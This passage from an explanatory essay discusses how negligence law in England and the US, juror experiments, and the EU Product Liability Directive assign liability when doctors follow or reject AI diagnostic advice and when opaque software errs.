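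Under England's *Bolam* test of 1957, a doctor can defend herself against a negligence claim by showing that a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, that opinion must also have a logical basis. A good test record might provide a logical basis for relying on a black box. A doctor who could say only that the hospital had bought the software would have a weaker defence.

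American courts have traditionally given great weight to what other doctors customarily do. In 2019 Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out what this means for a doctor who receives AI advice. Suppose most radiologists would treat the nodule as a scar and repeat the scan in three months:

- If she follows the flag and the biopsy collapses a healthy patient's lung, she has departed from normal practice and may be liable.
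- If she rejects the flag and a cancer grows, she has done what most of her colleagues would have done and has a good defence.

The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes much of the benefit of a model that is more accurate than they are. The incentive could reverse if radiologists came to rely on AI, because ignoring something it flagged would then be unusual.

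Jurors may give a doctor some credit for following an AI's advice, even when that advice departs from normal practice. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer reported an experiment in which about 2,000 American adults judged a doctor who had received advice from an AI and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she had followed it, but when it recommended unusual care, rejecting it did not protect her in the same way.

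In a later experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with about 56% if the radiologist had used no AI. Telling participants how often the AI's flags were wrong reduced the effect.

This suggests that a radiologist who rejects a flag should want the software's error rates in evidence. Neither experiment varied whether the AI gave an explanation, so they can't show whether a red patch would have helped or hurt her. It might help if it covered a text marker, which would support her decision to ignore the flag, or hurt if it covered visible new growth, which would make that decision look careless. The participants also answered a questionnaire about a short account, without hearing expert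 witnesses or deliberating for days as a real jury might.

Decided cases offer little guidance so far. *Ethical-legal implications of AI-powered healthcare in critical perspective* (Nasir, Siddiqui and Ahmed, 2025) describes responsibility for an erroneous AI diagnosis as unsettled around the world. Most of the relevant American decisions concern conventional software. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), for example, a patient suffered brain damage after surgery, and his family blamed an ordering program whose design had allegedly led the surgeon to think he had arranged continuous monitoring. A federal appeals court let the claim against the software company continue. That dispute was about a confusing screen, which experts could examine directly, whereas a claim about a neural network's mistake might be much harder to prove.

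### When opacity hurts the maker

A patient can also sue the company that made the software, and her chances may depend on how it reached the market. The US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks many claims under state law, because the FDA has already reviewed the device's safety and effectiveness in detail. Most AI devices came through the 510(k) route instead, which generally doesn't protect the manufacturer from those claims.

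If nobody understands how a network works, a patient may be unable to show what was wrong with it, which could help the company avoid liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, is meant to prevent this. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove that the software was defective or that it caused her injury, she only has to show that this is likely. The court must then presume it, and the company can try to prove otherwise.

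The directive doesn't require anyone to build an interpretable model. But a maker that can't explain why its software missed a cancer may find it harder to rebut the presumption, so it has a financial reason to be able to investigate its product.
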